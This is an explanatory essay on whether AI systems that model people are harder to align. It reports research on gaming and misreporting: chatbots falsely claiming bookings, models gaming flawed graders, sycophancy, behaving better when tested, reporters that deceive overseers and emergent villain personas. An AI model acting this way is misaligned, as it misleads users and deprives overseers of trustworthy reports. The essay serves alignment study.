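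The experiment also used a second language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This helped in some settings but backfired in one where users asked the chatbot to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Without the filter, the chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking. With the filter, it learned to talk users out of the trip, which the filter was less likely to catch. Because the second model was now part of training, it could no longer serve as an independent check. The users were all simulated, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward such behaviour, but it suggests that a small minority could be enough for a chatbot to learn it.

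A milder failure reached real users on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it three days later. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

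The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that its changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that the usual evaluations did not detect the problem and that the company had no specific test for excessive agreement. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but the company launched it because of good results in A/B tests, which compare two versions on different groups of users.

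Those A/B tests were a poor check because they relied on users' approval, which the new reward had already trained the model to win. The testers who had doubts applied a different standard. But OpenAI had changed several things at once, and The Decoder adds that a new memory feature strengthened the effect, so we can't tell from this case how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

Researchers disagree about whether better training can fix this. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites an experiment in which raters often preferred sycophantic answers to correct ones, and argues that no amount of preference data will remove the problem. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes a correction that stops the model from agreeing with users more often than it did before training, but otherwise keeps it as close as possible to the model that standard training would produce. This kind of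 correction works only for biases that developers already know about and can measure.

Even a system with exactly the right goal would not always give an auditor full information. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) shows that an assistant that shares the person's goal completely can still have reason to withhold information, for instance when the person follows the Boltzmann pattern and makes more mistakes between options close in value. Suppose that one of two bus routes is better by either 0.5 or 7.5, with equal chances, and that β = 1. A planner who knows only the average advantage, 4, chooses the better route 98% of the time. A planner who learns the exact figure chooses it 62% of the time when the advantage is 0.5 and almost always when it is 7.5, or 81% overall. Learning the figure lowers the planner's average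 gain from 3.93 to 3.90, so the assistant does better by withholding it.

Emmons and colleagues call this "interference" because a person who knows how the assistant behaves can correct for it and still form accurate beliefs. An auditor who doesn't know how the assistant behaves would have no reason to correct for it.

### Systems that recognise a test

The transit audit also assumes that the system will treat a real city as it treated the invented ones. A similar assumption was in doubt in Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint study with OpenAI. The researchers trained two OpenAI models to read and reason about rules against scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, before acting. OpenAI reported that the rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the models had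 also become better at recognising tests, and a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could produce the same fall.

Studies from 2026 differ on how much this awareness matters. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews an experiment in which researchers inserted or removed a model's reasoning about being tested and the rate of covert actions changed, which is good evidence that awareness can affect behaviour. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' mentions of being tested have little effect on what the models do.

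Such remarks may also be rare. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) used an automated judge to look for them, and found rates below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. Other studies may count differently. The judge's scoring guide in *Value Leakage* (2026), for example, includes comments about being in a simulated environment. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all the models it examined represent evaluation and real use differently somewhere in their internal layers. It also reports that an outside evaluator refused to issue an assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

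A system with no human model might still tell invented cities from real ones. For instance, generated street maps may be unusually regular, and a system that models only geometry could detect this. But the system would need at least an implicit human model to connect the regular streets with an evaluator who is deciding whether to trust it.

### When the grader is a program

Replacing the human judge with a program doesn't solve the problem, so human models are not its root. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested language models on eight tasks with flawed scoring. In a data-entry task, one of the files describing the work was empty, and the grader was a short program that checked only that every item had an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the grader's code and then invented a summary of the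 missing article. In two coding tasks, one of the tests expected a wrong output, and some models wrote programs that produced it.

Every frontier model in the study gamed the scoring at least sometimes in most of the tasks. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of openly available models, before and after reinforcement learning on problems that a program can mark, such as mathematics and coding. Gaming became 32% to 170% more common after that training, depending on the pair. The average rise was 301% in the coding tasks and 43% in the others. Giving the models a way to decline the task, or telling them not to exploit the flaw, reduced the gaming but didn't end it. The researchers cite earlier studies that link such gaming to broader misbehaviour.

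Gaming therefore requires a model of the scorer, and the scorer need not be human. Removing human feedback would not protect a system from Goodhart's law, but it could still help with the audit, because learning the flaws of a format checker does not teach a system the flaws of a human reader. Anyone who compared the invented summary with the empty file would see the problem immediately. Wen and colleagues mention an older case in which a model trained on an automatic score for summaries wrote barely readable text, which a human reader would notice at once.

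Their own programming experiment shows how this protection can fail. They based the reward on the two simplest tests for each problem because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on about 2.4 simple tests per program. The correlation between this reward and the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between evaluators. The verdicts correlated less well, at 0.49, with whether the programs were correct. No person rated the model's programs during this stage of training, yet people accepted more of its wrong programs afterwards. Chandna and colleagues point out that the experiment's code also cut short many of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code that was hard to check. The weaknesses shared by the reward and the evaluators may therefore explain only part of the effect.

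Whether the grader and the auditor miss the same mistakes is a better test of an audit than whether the grader is human. A second panel of people may add little if the system has learned from the first, since the evaluators agreed with each other more than with the truth. The test also allows developers to keep a human model and change the auditor. They could run the transit plan through a traffic simulator that played no part in training, which would reveal overcrowded trains whatever the system knew about planners. But they would still need human judgement for questions such as whether a neighbourhood would mind the noise.

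## How close is understanding people to manipulating or deceiving them?

A system that can predict which flaws auditors will overlook may get a bad plan approved. If it understands people well, it could also hide what it is doing or persuade the auditors. *Thoughts on Human Models* lists this among the risks from bugs, meaning mistakes that make a system slightly different from the one its developers intended. Kumar and Garrabrant wrote that human modelling "is very close to human manipulation in design space".

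Design space is the range of systems someone could build, arranged so that similar systems are near each other. Kumar and Garrabrant want all the systems near the intended one to be safe, because developers may accidentally build a nearby one instead.

Suppose a hospital has a system that explains operations to patients. The system predicts how a patient will respond to each of two explanations.

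| Explanation | Chance that the patient understands the risks | Chance that the patient consents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 90% | 60% |
| Soothing | 50% | 85% |

A system that aims to maximise patients' understanding gives the full explanation, while one that aims to maximise consent gives the soothing one. Both use the same human model and differ only in their objective. A programmer could confuse the two objectives, or the hospital could reward consent because it is easier to record. A system that could not predict patients' responses would be unable to pick the more persuasive explanation, but also unable to pick the clearer one.

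The example shows why the change can be small, but the 2019 post gives no estimate of how often developers would make it.

### What an overseer can tell apart

In his 2021 conversation with Shah, Garrabrant still thought that a system that models people might start to manipulate them. But he now judged how close modeling is to manipulation more by whether an overseer who looks inside the system could tell them apart.

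Garrabrant hoped that interpretability tools might one day let an overseer enforce a ban on all thinking about people. He saw no hope of enforcing a narrower rule that allows a system to model people but forbids it to manipulate them. His example was iterated amplification, where an overseer would find a human model even in a system that works as intended.

The stricter rule also makes alarms more informative. If a system that designs magnets starts to represent what its overseer believes, the overseer has good reason to stop it. The same alarm would go off constantly at the hospital, because its system represents patients' beliefs in every conversation.

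Researchers can look for such representations with probes, which are small classifiers that read a particular fact from a network's internal values. A probe for what the patient believes would give similar readings in both versions of the hospital's system. A probe for manipulation would have to detect how the system uses that information. Training one requires labelled examples, and researchers can label only manipulation they have recognised or deliberately produced. The probe might miss manipulation that arises by accident and works differently inside the network.

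Shah agreed that oversight becomes harder as the wanted behaviour gets closer to manipulation, but he was much more optimistic about overseeing such systems. He mentioned training a system on cases designed to make it misbehave, searching a network for concepts related to deception, and checking what the system would have done in other circumstances. In the hospital example, an overseer could change the system's predictions so that it no longer expected the soothing explanation to make consent more likely. If the system then switched to the full explanation, it had probably chosen the soothing one to get consent.

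Neither Garrabrant nor Shah offered measurements, and Garrabrant gave only a "moderate probability" to his claim that systems that do not model people would be significantly easier to align. He still identified a real difference between the two rules, because detecting the subject of a system's reasoning takes less information than detecting its purpose. How much this matters depends on whether checks like Shah's work on systems more complicated than the one in the hospital example.

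A rule against modelling humans may also be too narrow. An agent is anything that pursues goals by acting on what it observes. A system that understood agents in general could work out, without knowing any human psychology, that someone watching a camera will act on the picture and that a false picture will lead to a different action. Similarly, a poker program can learn to bluff by playing against itself, without any data about people.

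If the overseer also forbids reasoning about agents, the rule excludes many more systems. AlphaZero's search assumes an opponent who chooses good moves, which is a minimal model of an agent. Work on auctions or computer security would be impossible without such models, though much of physics and chemistry could continue. Allowing general reasoning about agents carries some risk, but probably less than allowing detailed human models. The poker program, for example, can bluff without any information about which story would convince a safety inspector.

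### The diamond in the vault

A system can also mislead people without having a goal that deception would serve, for example because it has learned to answer questions as its trainers would. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains this problem with an AI system that guards a diamond. Latent knowledge is information that a system has and uses but does not report.

The diamond sits in a vault full of sensors and machinery too complicated for a person to operate. One part of the system, the predictor, uses the camera's view and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show afterwards. The system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions might let a thief take the diamond while a doctored camera still shows it.

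To predict that video correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering in some form. The developers therefore add a second part, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train the reporter on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer honestly in cases people can't judge.

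Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. The "direct translator" finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into words. The "human simulator" works out what a human judge who watched the predicted video would believe, and gives that as its answer instead of reporting the predictor's information. Christiano calls this the instrumental policy.

| Case | Camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
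| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training: nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Training: a clumsy thief takes it | Empty stand | No | No |
| Later use: a thief takes it and doctors the camera | Diamond | No | Yes |

The reporters give different answers only in the last row, and the developers can't include cases like that in training because they don't know the right answers. If people mislabel even a few training examples, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces their mistakes.

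### Why predicting the judge can be easier than honesty

Equal scores don't determine which reporter training will produce. Training tends to favour simpler solutions, and Christiano argued in 2021 that the instrumental policy is simpler to learn for a system that already models people. An honest reporter needs a kind of dictionary that connects the system's own concepts to human words. But a system that can predict what people say already has a model of how they use words. The instrumental policy reuses that model, while the honest one has to store much of the same information a second time.

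He illustrated this with invented figures. If the system's model of the world is a trillion bits long, the honest policy might need another 10,000 bits for its dictionary, and the instrumental policy only 1,000 to find the human model and get an answer from it.

honest policy: N + 10,000

instrumental policy: N + 1,000

If every extra bit halves the chance that training finds a solution, the instrumental policy is 2^9,000 times as likely. Real training does not follow this rule exactly, and nobody has measured the two lengths.

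Christiano also sketched a way to cancel the advantage. Training would first fix half of the world model along with both ways of answering, which takes N/2 + 11,000 bits. It would then fill in the rest so that the two ways agree on questions with trusted answers. Very few possible models of people would use words correctly on all those questions, so the requirement supplies about 10,000 bits of information. Filling in the rest then takes only N/2 − 10,000 bits, and the total is N + 1,000, the same as for the instrumental policy. This would remove honesty's disadvantage without giving it an advantage, and he did not expect the details to hold up.

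The instrumental policy becomes more complex if the system has no human model to reuse, although Christiano doubts that developers could keep a capable system so ignorant of people. In the vault example, the reporter might have to build a model of the judge from nothing. Christiano and colleagues at first expect this to help, because a model of a whole person sounds longer than a dictionary. But the dictionary could also become very long. If the predictor describes the room atom by atom, the direct translator needs a rule for recognising a diamond among the atoms. Such rules have no obvious limit on their length, whereas the model of the judge stays the same size. Removing the human model therefore weakens the argument that the reporter will learn to answer dishonestly, but does not refute it.

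Better training examples might separate the two reporters. One person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the cases truthfully. A reporter that copied a casual observer would get these cases wrong. One that checked everything a very careful person could think of would get them right, but would still miss tampering that relied on physics no human understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but the predictor might still learn faster than people and their assistants could follow, unless the developers used far more computing power for the assistants than for the predictor.

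Developers could also penalise a reporter for using the predictor's later calculations. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has calculated where the diamond is, while the human simulator seems to need the final video. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample in which a thief tampers with the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. The predictor can then calculate that people will believe the diamond is safe before it calculates whether the thief takes it. A reporter that gives the earliest available answer would say that the diamond is there.

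Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe a plausible case in which it fails. They chose this standard because they fear that methods that work on today's systems could fail on much more capable ones, with little time to find replacements. Their counterexamples are therefore little evidence of how often training would produce a human simulator. They were also hopeful in 2021 and expected significant progress within a year.

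### Later proofs and tests

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gave an honourable mention to a strategy that compares two worlds with identical camera views, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which a thief has taken it. The human simulator gives the same answers in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. A reporter could still meet that test by changing its answer about something irrelevant. The center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a later approach, which tries to distinguish cases where the predictor forecasts that the diamond will stay from cases where it forecasts tampering, by flagging predictions that it reaches by an unusual internal route.

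Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, put the problem into mathematical form. They distinguish truthful answers, which are correct, from honest ones, which give the system's own best guess. For a question about a quantity Y, the answer y is honest if, for every alternative y′,

P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = y′ | o)

where P is the system's own probability and o is what it has observed. A system can be honest about things it is wrong about. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable settings, a capable enough system with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful, so developers might hope to train honesty by rewarding correct answers.

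Their other theorems limit that hope. If the evaluator makes mistakes that a system can learn to predict, every system that maximizes the evaluator's rewards will copy the evaluator's judgments. Suppose an engineer labels 1,000 programs as correct or faulty and always overlooks one kind of fault, which occurs in ten of them. A system that reports faults honestly agrees with the engineer 990 times, while one that predicts the engineer's label agrees every time.

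If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, the system may or may not turn out honest. A training method that judges only behaviour, and treats all systems that do perfectly in training as equally good, isn't guaranteed to produce an honest one.

The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It rules out certainty of success but gives no probability of failure, and real training favors some solutions over others. Developers could also use interpretability tools to reward a system for what happens inside it, which the theorem does not cover. The model assumes that people and the system divide the world into the same set of quantities, so it leaves out the difficulty that arises when they don't.

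The theorems apply to any evaluator, human or not, so a system that has learned to predict an automatic checker can give dishonest answers without having a model of humans.

A convincing experiment is hard to design. Christiano and colleagues count an answer as a failure only if the system understands the question, the answer is clearly wrong, and the system knows better. The story experiment by Wen's team does not meet the last condition, because the model usually could not have known the right answer. Claude Sonnet 3.7's invented summary comes closer, but nobody asked the model whether the article existed.

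The paper by Friedl and colleagues contains no experiments. It cites a 2023 benchmark for detecting tampered measurements and work from 2024 and 2025 on predicting a language model's beliefs from its internal values. It also calls for studies of whether honesty on easy questions carries over to hard ones. Such studies would help settle part of the disagreement between Garrabrant and Shah. Shah expected, with many caveats, that training would usually produce the behaviour developers intended.

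Another proposal allows detailed human models but tries to remove the system's reason to misuse them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* describes a "Scientist AI" that would predict how people plan, deceive and react, but would not choose its predictions for their effect on the world. In the hospital, it would report both columns of the table and have no preference about which explanation the patient hears. On this view, a system can understand people without being close to manipulating them. But developers would still have to confirm that the predictor is honest, and Friedl and colleagues note that their results also apply to such systems.

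### AI systems against expert persuaders

The 2019 argument assumes a system that understands people could influence them effectively. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether current systems can persuade people better than skilled humans can. They ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

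In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the results with those of participants who chatted with GPT-4o about a neutral topic. The human persuaders could win up to £1,000, except for the randomly chosen laypeople, the best of whom got £10.

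| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in agreement, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | Three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Seven days' notice of the topics | 6.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | About eight paid hours of research | 8.3 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | Eight more hours, with practice against the AI | 9.7 |

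The AI systems shifted agreement by about 13 points. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics themselves. Coaching let them see what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations, but it produced no statistically significant improvement in their results. No individual human persuader in the first two experiments had a higher estimated effect than the AI average.

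In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by about 21 pence compared with a neutral conversation. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by about 7 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Participants were paid volunteers who talked to strangers for about 14 minutes, so the results may not apply to people who have no reason to keep reading. An inspector who questions a system about its own plan does have a reason to keep reading, and may have to decide long before the effect fades.

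GPT-4o held the neutral conversations and was also one of the persuaders, so a prompt was enough to turn a chat partner into an effective advocate. This supports Kumar and Garrabrant's claim about closeness in one respect. But the researchers asked for persuasion, so the experiments do not show that systems attempt it unprompted. Persuasion is also broader than manipulation, because a person may change their mind for good reasons.

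The evidence on why the AI won fits the 2019 argument less well. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Under those limits, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and across the groups the number of claims predicted most of the differences in persuasion. The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from the amount of information it supplied, with no sign that it needed a better understanding of each listener.

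In the three experiments on opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI to persuade people with information, so they did not test how well it could exploit a detailed psychological profile. They also did not compare it with a system that knew little about people, which would have shown how much its human model contributed. An AI that persuades with information could still mislead an auditor. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false.

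## Do models of people make the worst failures worse?

Besides manipulation, *Thoughts on Human Models* links human models to four other dangers: mistaken objectives, threats, mind crime and unexpected agents. The first two concern how bad a failure could get. Whatever the chance that a bug leads to catastrophe, Kumar and Garrabrant expect the worst outcomes to be more likely with a human model, because a system needs information about people to aim at what they most want to avoid.

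### A reversed sign

If developers build a system for one limited task so badly that it pursues some objective without limit, Kumar and Garrabrant would prefer that objective to be abstract, such as solving puzzles. Their toy example of a mistake is a flipped sign, which would make AlphaZero learn to lose at chess. The same mistake in a system that had learned what people want would make it seek out whatever they most dislike.

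Researchers at OpenAI once made this mistake on a small scale. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes how they trained GPT-2, an early language model, with a forerunner of the InstructGPT method. In one task, labelers read a passage from a book with four possible continuations and chose the happiest. Their instructions told them to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. Besides the reward learned from these choices, the training included a penalty for drifting away from the original GPT-2, which kept the text fluent. At best, such training gives each continuation y a probability proportional to

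ρ(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where ρ(y) is its probability under the original model, r(y) is its predicted reward and β is the weight of the penalty.

While reorganising their code, the researchers introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward, changing r(y) in the formula to −r(y). This alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the text stayed fluent while the preferences were reversed. Some invented figures, with β = 1, show how much this matters.

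| Continuation | Original probability | Predicted reward | After correct training | After the bug |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Happy | 30% | 2 | 76% | 1% |
| Neutral | 69% | 0 | 24% | 14% |
| Sexually explicit | 1% | −6 | Almost 0% | 85% |

The real model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the training and noticed the problem only after the training had finished. They suggested that any labeler should be able to stop a training run, as workers at Toyota can stop the assembly line by pulling a cord.

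The instruction about explicit text was a safeguard, but the bug made explicit text the target. If the reward had depended only on sentence length, the same bug would have produced sentences of the wrong length. A system could also end up with reversed preferences without a programming error. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a person's behaviour fits a reversed set of preferences just as well as it fits the correct set.

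The incident is weaker evidence about advanced systems. The text became offensive instead of meaningless only because two signs flipped together, and anyone who read a sample would have seen the problem. Leaving out the human model would not make an unlimited objective safe, because a system that pursued puzzles without limit might take resources that people need to live. The argument therefore matters most to someone who thinks that some outcomes, such as a world where people stay alive in conditions they hate, are worse than extinction and likely enough to influence a design.

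### Threats

A system can also become dangerous because its developers encoded human values correctly. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that other actors could then try to control the system by threatening those values.

Suppose an AI system runs a region's water supply and acts to protect the people who live there. A criminal group demands £10 million and threatens to poison a reservoir. The system counts the poisoning as a loss of £500 million, so paying looks like the better choice. A system designed only to maintain water pressure would ignore the threat, so the group would have no reason to make it. If the group did carry out its threat, the result could be as bad as if a sign error had reversed the system's goal, because blackmailers choose a harm that their victims dread.

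This argument applies only if the system has a goal of protecting people as well as a model of them. A system that only predicts what people will write has no such goal, so blackmailers gain nothing by threatening people to influence it. Removing human values from the water system might not protect the region, because the group could threaten the human operators instead. The system adds to the danger if it controls more than the operators do or gives in to threats more easily.

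Developers could instead build a system that never gives in to threats. Blackmailers who knew this would have little to gain from threatening it, but those who didn't might still poison the reservoir. The system would also have to distinguish threats from honest warnings and ordinary bargaining. Kumar and Garrabrant devote only a few sentences to threats and do not estimate how likely they are.

### Mind crime

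Mind crime, or mistreating beings inside a computation, could happen even if a system works exactly as its developers intended. Suppose a hospital uses a system to find the kindest way to tell a patient about a fatal illness. The system simulates the patient's reaction to 10,000 wordings and picks the best. If each simulation feels what the patient would feel, the system causes grief 10,000 times in order to make the news a little easier for the patient.

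For this to be true, a computation must be able to have experiences. Some philosophers deny this because they think consciousness depends on living tissue. The simulation must also reproduce whatever produces experience in people, not just their behaviour. Kumar and Garrabrant claim only that models of humans may end up sharing the properties that make humans morally relevant.

The claim is most plausible for a simulation that copies a patient's brain cell by cell. Anyone who accepts that computations can have experiences would find it hard to explain why this one had none. InstructGPT's reward network only takes in an answer and returns a score, so there is little reason to think it contains anything like a simulated contractor. Many useful predictions about people don't require simulating a person. An insurer can predict how many drivers will crash next year without modelling any driver's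 thoughts.

The risk could grow if more accurate predictions require more detailed models, and nobody knows how detailed a model would have to be to have experiences. But avoiding human models would not remove the risk. Kumar and Garrabrant think many kinds of computation might produce morally relevant beings. Simulated creatures in the computer-generated worlds they favour for training might also be able to suffer, even if none resembled a human. Human models are a special concern mainly because we already know that humans can suffer.

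### Unexpected agents

Human models might also produce goal-directed parts that nobody intended. People often choose actions for their expected results, so predicting them may involve a form of planning. To predict what a general will do, for instance, a system may need to work out which manoeuvre would best achieve the general's aims. Kumar and Garrabrant describe the problem as a search for good predictors in a space that includes goal-directed reasoners. The search might select one of these reasoners, and its goal might differ from the developers'.

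They think human models increase this risk only slightly. One reason to agree is that planning is useful for most difficult tasks, so systems without human models would often need it too. AlphaZero's look-ahead search is one example.

### Is a good imitator of humans safe?

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would threaten human survival. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An AI that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a very poor imitation of a human, and an advanced imitator would probably imitate humans well. If Cohen and Hutter are right, a more accurate human model makes this kind of system safer.

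One argument that Cohen and Hutter reject, which they attribute to Yudkowsky, is close to Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about unexpected agents. According to this argument, an imitator that predicts people's plans must contain a part that can plan, and this part might discover that controlling humans is the best way to achieve its ends. Cohen and Hutter reply that a plan inside a computer does nothing until something carries it out. To predict a factory manager, the planning part might work out which emails and payments would get computers built. The imitator can then predict what the manager will type, but the planning part cannot send the emails itself.

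A more worrying possibility is that a hidden agent imitates humans during training, so that training leaves it unchanged, and pursues its own goal afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues raised this possibility in 2019. Cohen and Hutter think it is unlikely in an imitator. They argue that the agent only needs to affect the current prediction to be useful in training, so it doesn't need to believe in a world that continues after the calculation ends. The network would also contain a part that works out what a human would do, and the agent would only approve that part's answer every time. Training would therefore tend to replace the agent with something simpler or more useful, although they admit that this argument is not decisive.

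Krueger objects that an imitator might learn "achieve this goal in the best way" instead of "achieve this goal as a human would", because the first rule can be simpler. For many goals, the best way might include taking control of the world to ensure success. Cohen and Hutter answer that no person in the training data behaves like this, so the data would count strongly against the simpler rule.

In the online discussion *Just Imitate Humans?*, a critic doubted that this would happen soon enough. Neural networks often seem to learn in jumps, so a network might learn to plan before it learns the limits of human planning, and it could be dangerous in between. Developers could reduce that danger by not letting the system act until it has finished learning, but they would have to recognise when training was complete.

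The historical part of the argument is also weaker than it looks, because no human has ever had the means to take total control. A faithful copy of an ambitious politician might do so if it had enough power. *Just Imitate Humans?* opens by proposing to run very many imitators at much faster than human speed, which could give them abilities that no group of humans has had. Cohen and Hutter's other premise is stronger, since even a tyrant usually wants subjects. But it is only a reason to expect that people would survive, and a good imitation of a cruel person would still treat them cruelly.

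Relying on imitation has some mathematical support. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) proves finite limits on an imitator's errors even when its surroundings never reset and it can't start again after a mistake. However, according to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), there is no reason to expect pure imitation to produce a system more capable than the people it imitates.

Developers who want more capable systems usually add reinforcement learning. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) write in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that all leading language models combine an imitator with training for reward, plus a penalty for departing from the imitator. They show that this penalty can fail to control the system's behaviour when the imitator is a Bayesian predictor, which weighs many possible explanations of the person it imitates. The GPT-2 incident was a simpler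 failure, but it also shows that a system can stay close to human writing and still behave very badly. So even if a pure imitator would be safe, its safety gives little assurance about the assistants that companies sell.

### Characters learned from text

Another of the six arguments is about fictional characters. Branwen suggested in 2022 that a model of human text might treat its own output as the early life of a superintelligent AI, and continue the story until the AI takes over the world. Cohen and Hutter reply that human authors don't know how to take over the world, so a good imitation of their stories wouldn't include a plan that works. This reasonably answers a claim about extinction, but a model imitating a villain can do harm without such a plan.

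In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a narrow flaw in training can make a language model behave like a villain. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code, and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect with bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

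To find out why, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into separate features that often correspond to recognisable ideas. They compared GPT-4o before and after the harmful training and looked for features that had become more active. Of these, a "toxic persona" feature affected misalignment most. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives examples of text that activates it, including quotations from a Nazi war criminal and a scheming character in fan fiction. Strengthening the feature in the original GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models made such answers less common.

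They attribute this to what the model learned before the harmful training. Human text contains many characters who give bad advice, and a model that learns to imitate them gets better at giving it. But those characters also lie, threaten and break the law, so the model picks up these habits too. The researchers found further support when they rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning, for wrong answers. Its reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona", although its only feedback was a score for each answer.

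These results bear most directly on the argument about mistaken objectives. The flaw in training concerned car maintenance, but the model's knowledge of human characters turned it into a willingness to harm people in many other ways. Training AlphaZero on bad moves would only make it play badly, because it has no knowledge of villains to draw on. The results also give limited support to the argument about unexpected agents, since a persona is a human-like pattern of behaviour that nobody meant to build into the assistant. However, Wang and colleagues measured misalignment mainly through written answers to 44 prompts, which do not show that the persona makes long-term plans or has goals of its own. The experiments did not test responses to threats, and they give no reason to think the toxic persona can suffer.

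Later studies support much of this explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the relevant pattern of internal activity before any harmful training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before such training could help predict how badly it would later answer particular questions.

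*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) studied four openly available models. After the models were trained on harmful advice, 17–35% of their answers to a set of open-ended questions were misaligned. In one model, strengthening a single feature was enough to make 62% of the answers misaligned. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that activated such features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Training the models on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but training them on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The format or wording of the training data must also matter, so removing villain stories from the original data might not solve the problem.

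The same features can help developers notice the problem early. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona was already more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad and their tests detected no misalignment. They could also reverse most of the effect with little data. Training on 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated misaligned answers in the model trained on insecure code, and a similar amount of good health advice reduced them to 0.5%. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that harmful training also weakens some other features, and that strengthening them can make the model behave well again. This kind of failure is easier to repair because a model that has learned about people has also learned about helpful people.

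*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers another explanation, in which harmful training damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart. It proposes repeating the training while keeping the model's questionnaire answers in other characters the same as before. If the assistant still became malicious, it would probably have shifted towards a harmful character without losing that ability. If it did not, the damage would be a better explanation, and the comparison with a reversed sign would fit less well.

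## How could a safe system be built without human models?

Developers who want to avoid human models can limit what a system learns or reasons about to a narrow subject, such as magnet design or theorem proving. They can also use safety methods whose definitions do not mention people, such as a penalty for side effects or a mathematical proof. These approaches usually still depend on someone's preferences, as critics point out, but a developer can write a preference down without giving the system a model of the people who hold it.

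### The behaviourist genie

Yudkowsky's behaviourist genie is a task-performing AI that must not model minds in detail. The name alludes to B. F. Skinner's school of psychology, which avoided talk of people's inner lives. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* explains that the AI could still use an approved class of simpler models. A genie that designs buildings, for example, might model people's height and walking speed, but not their beliefs.

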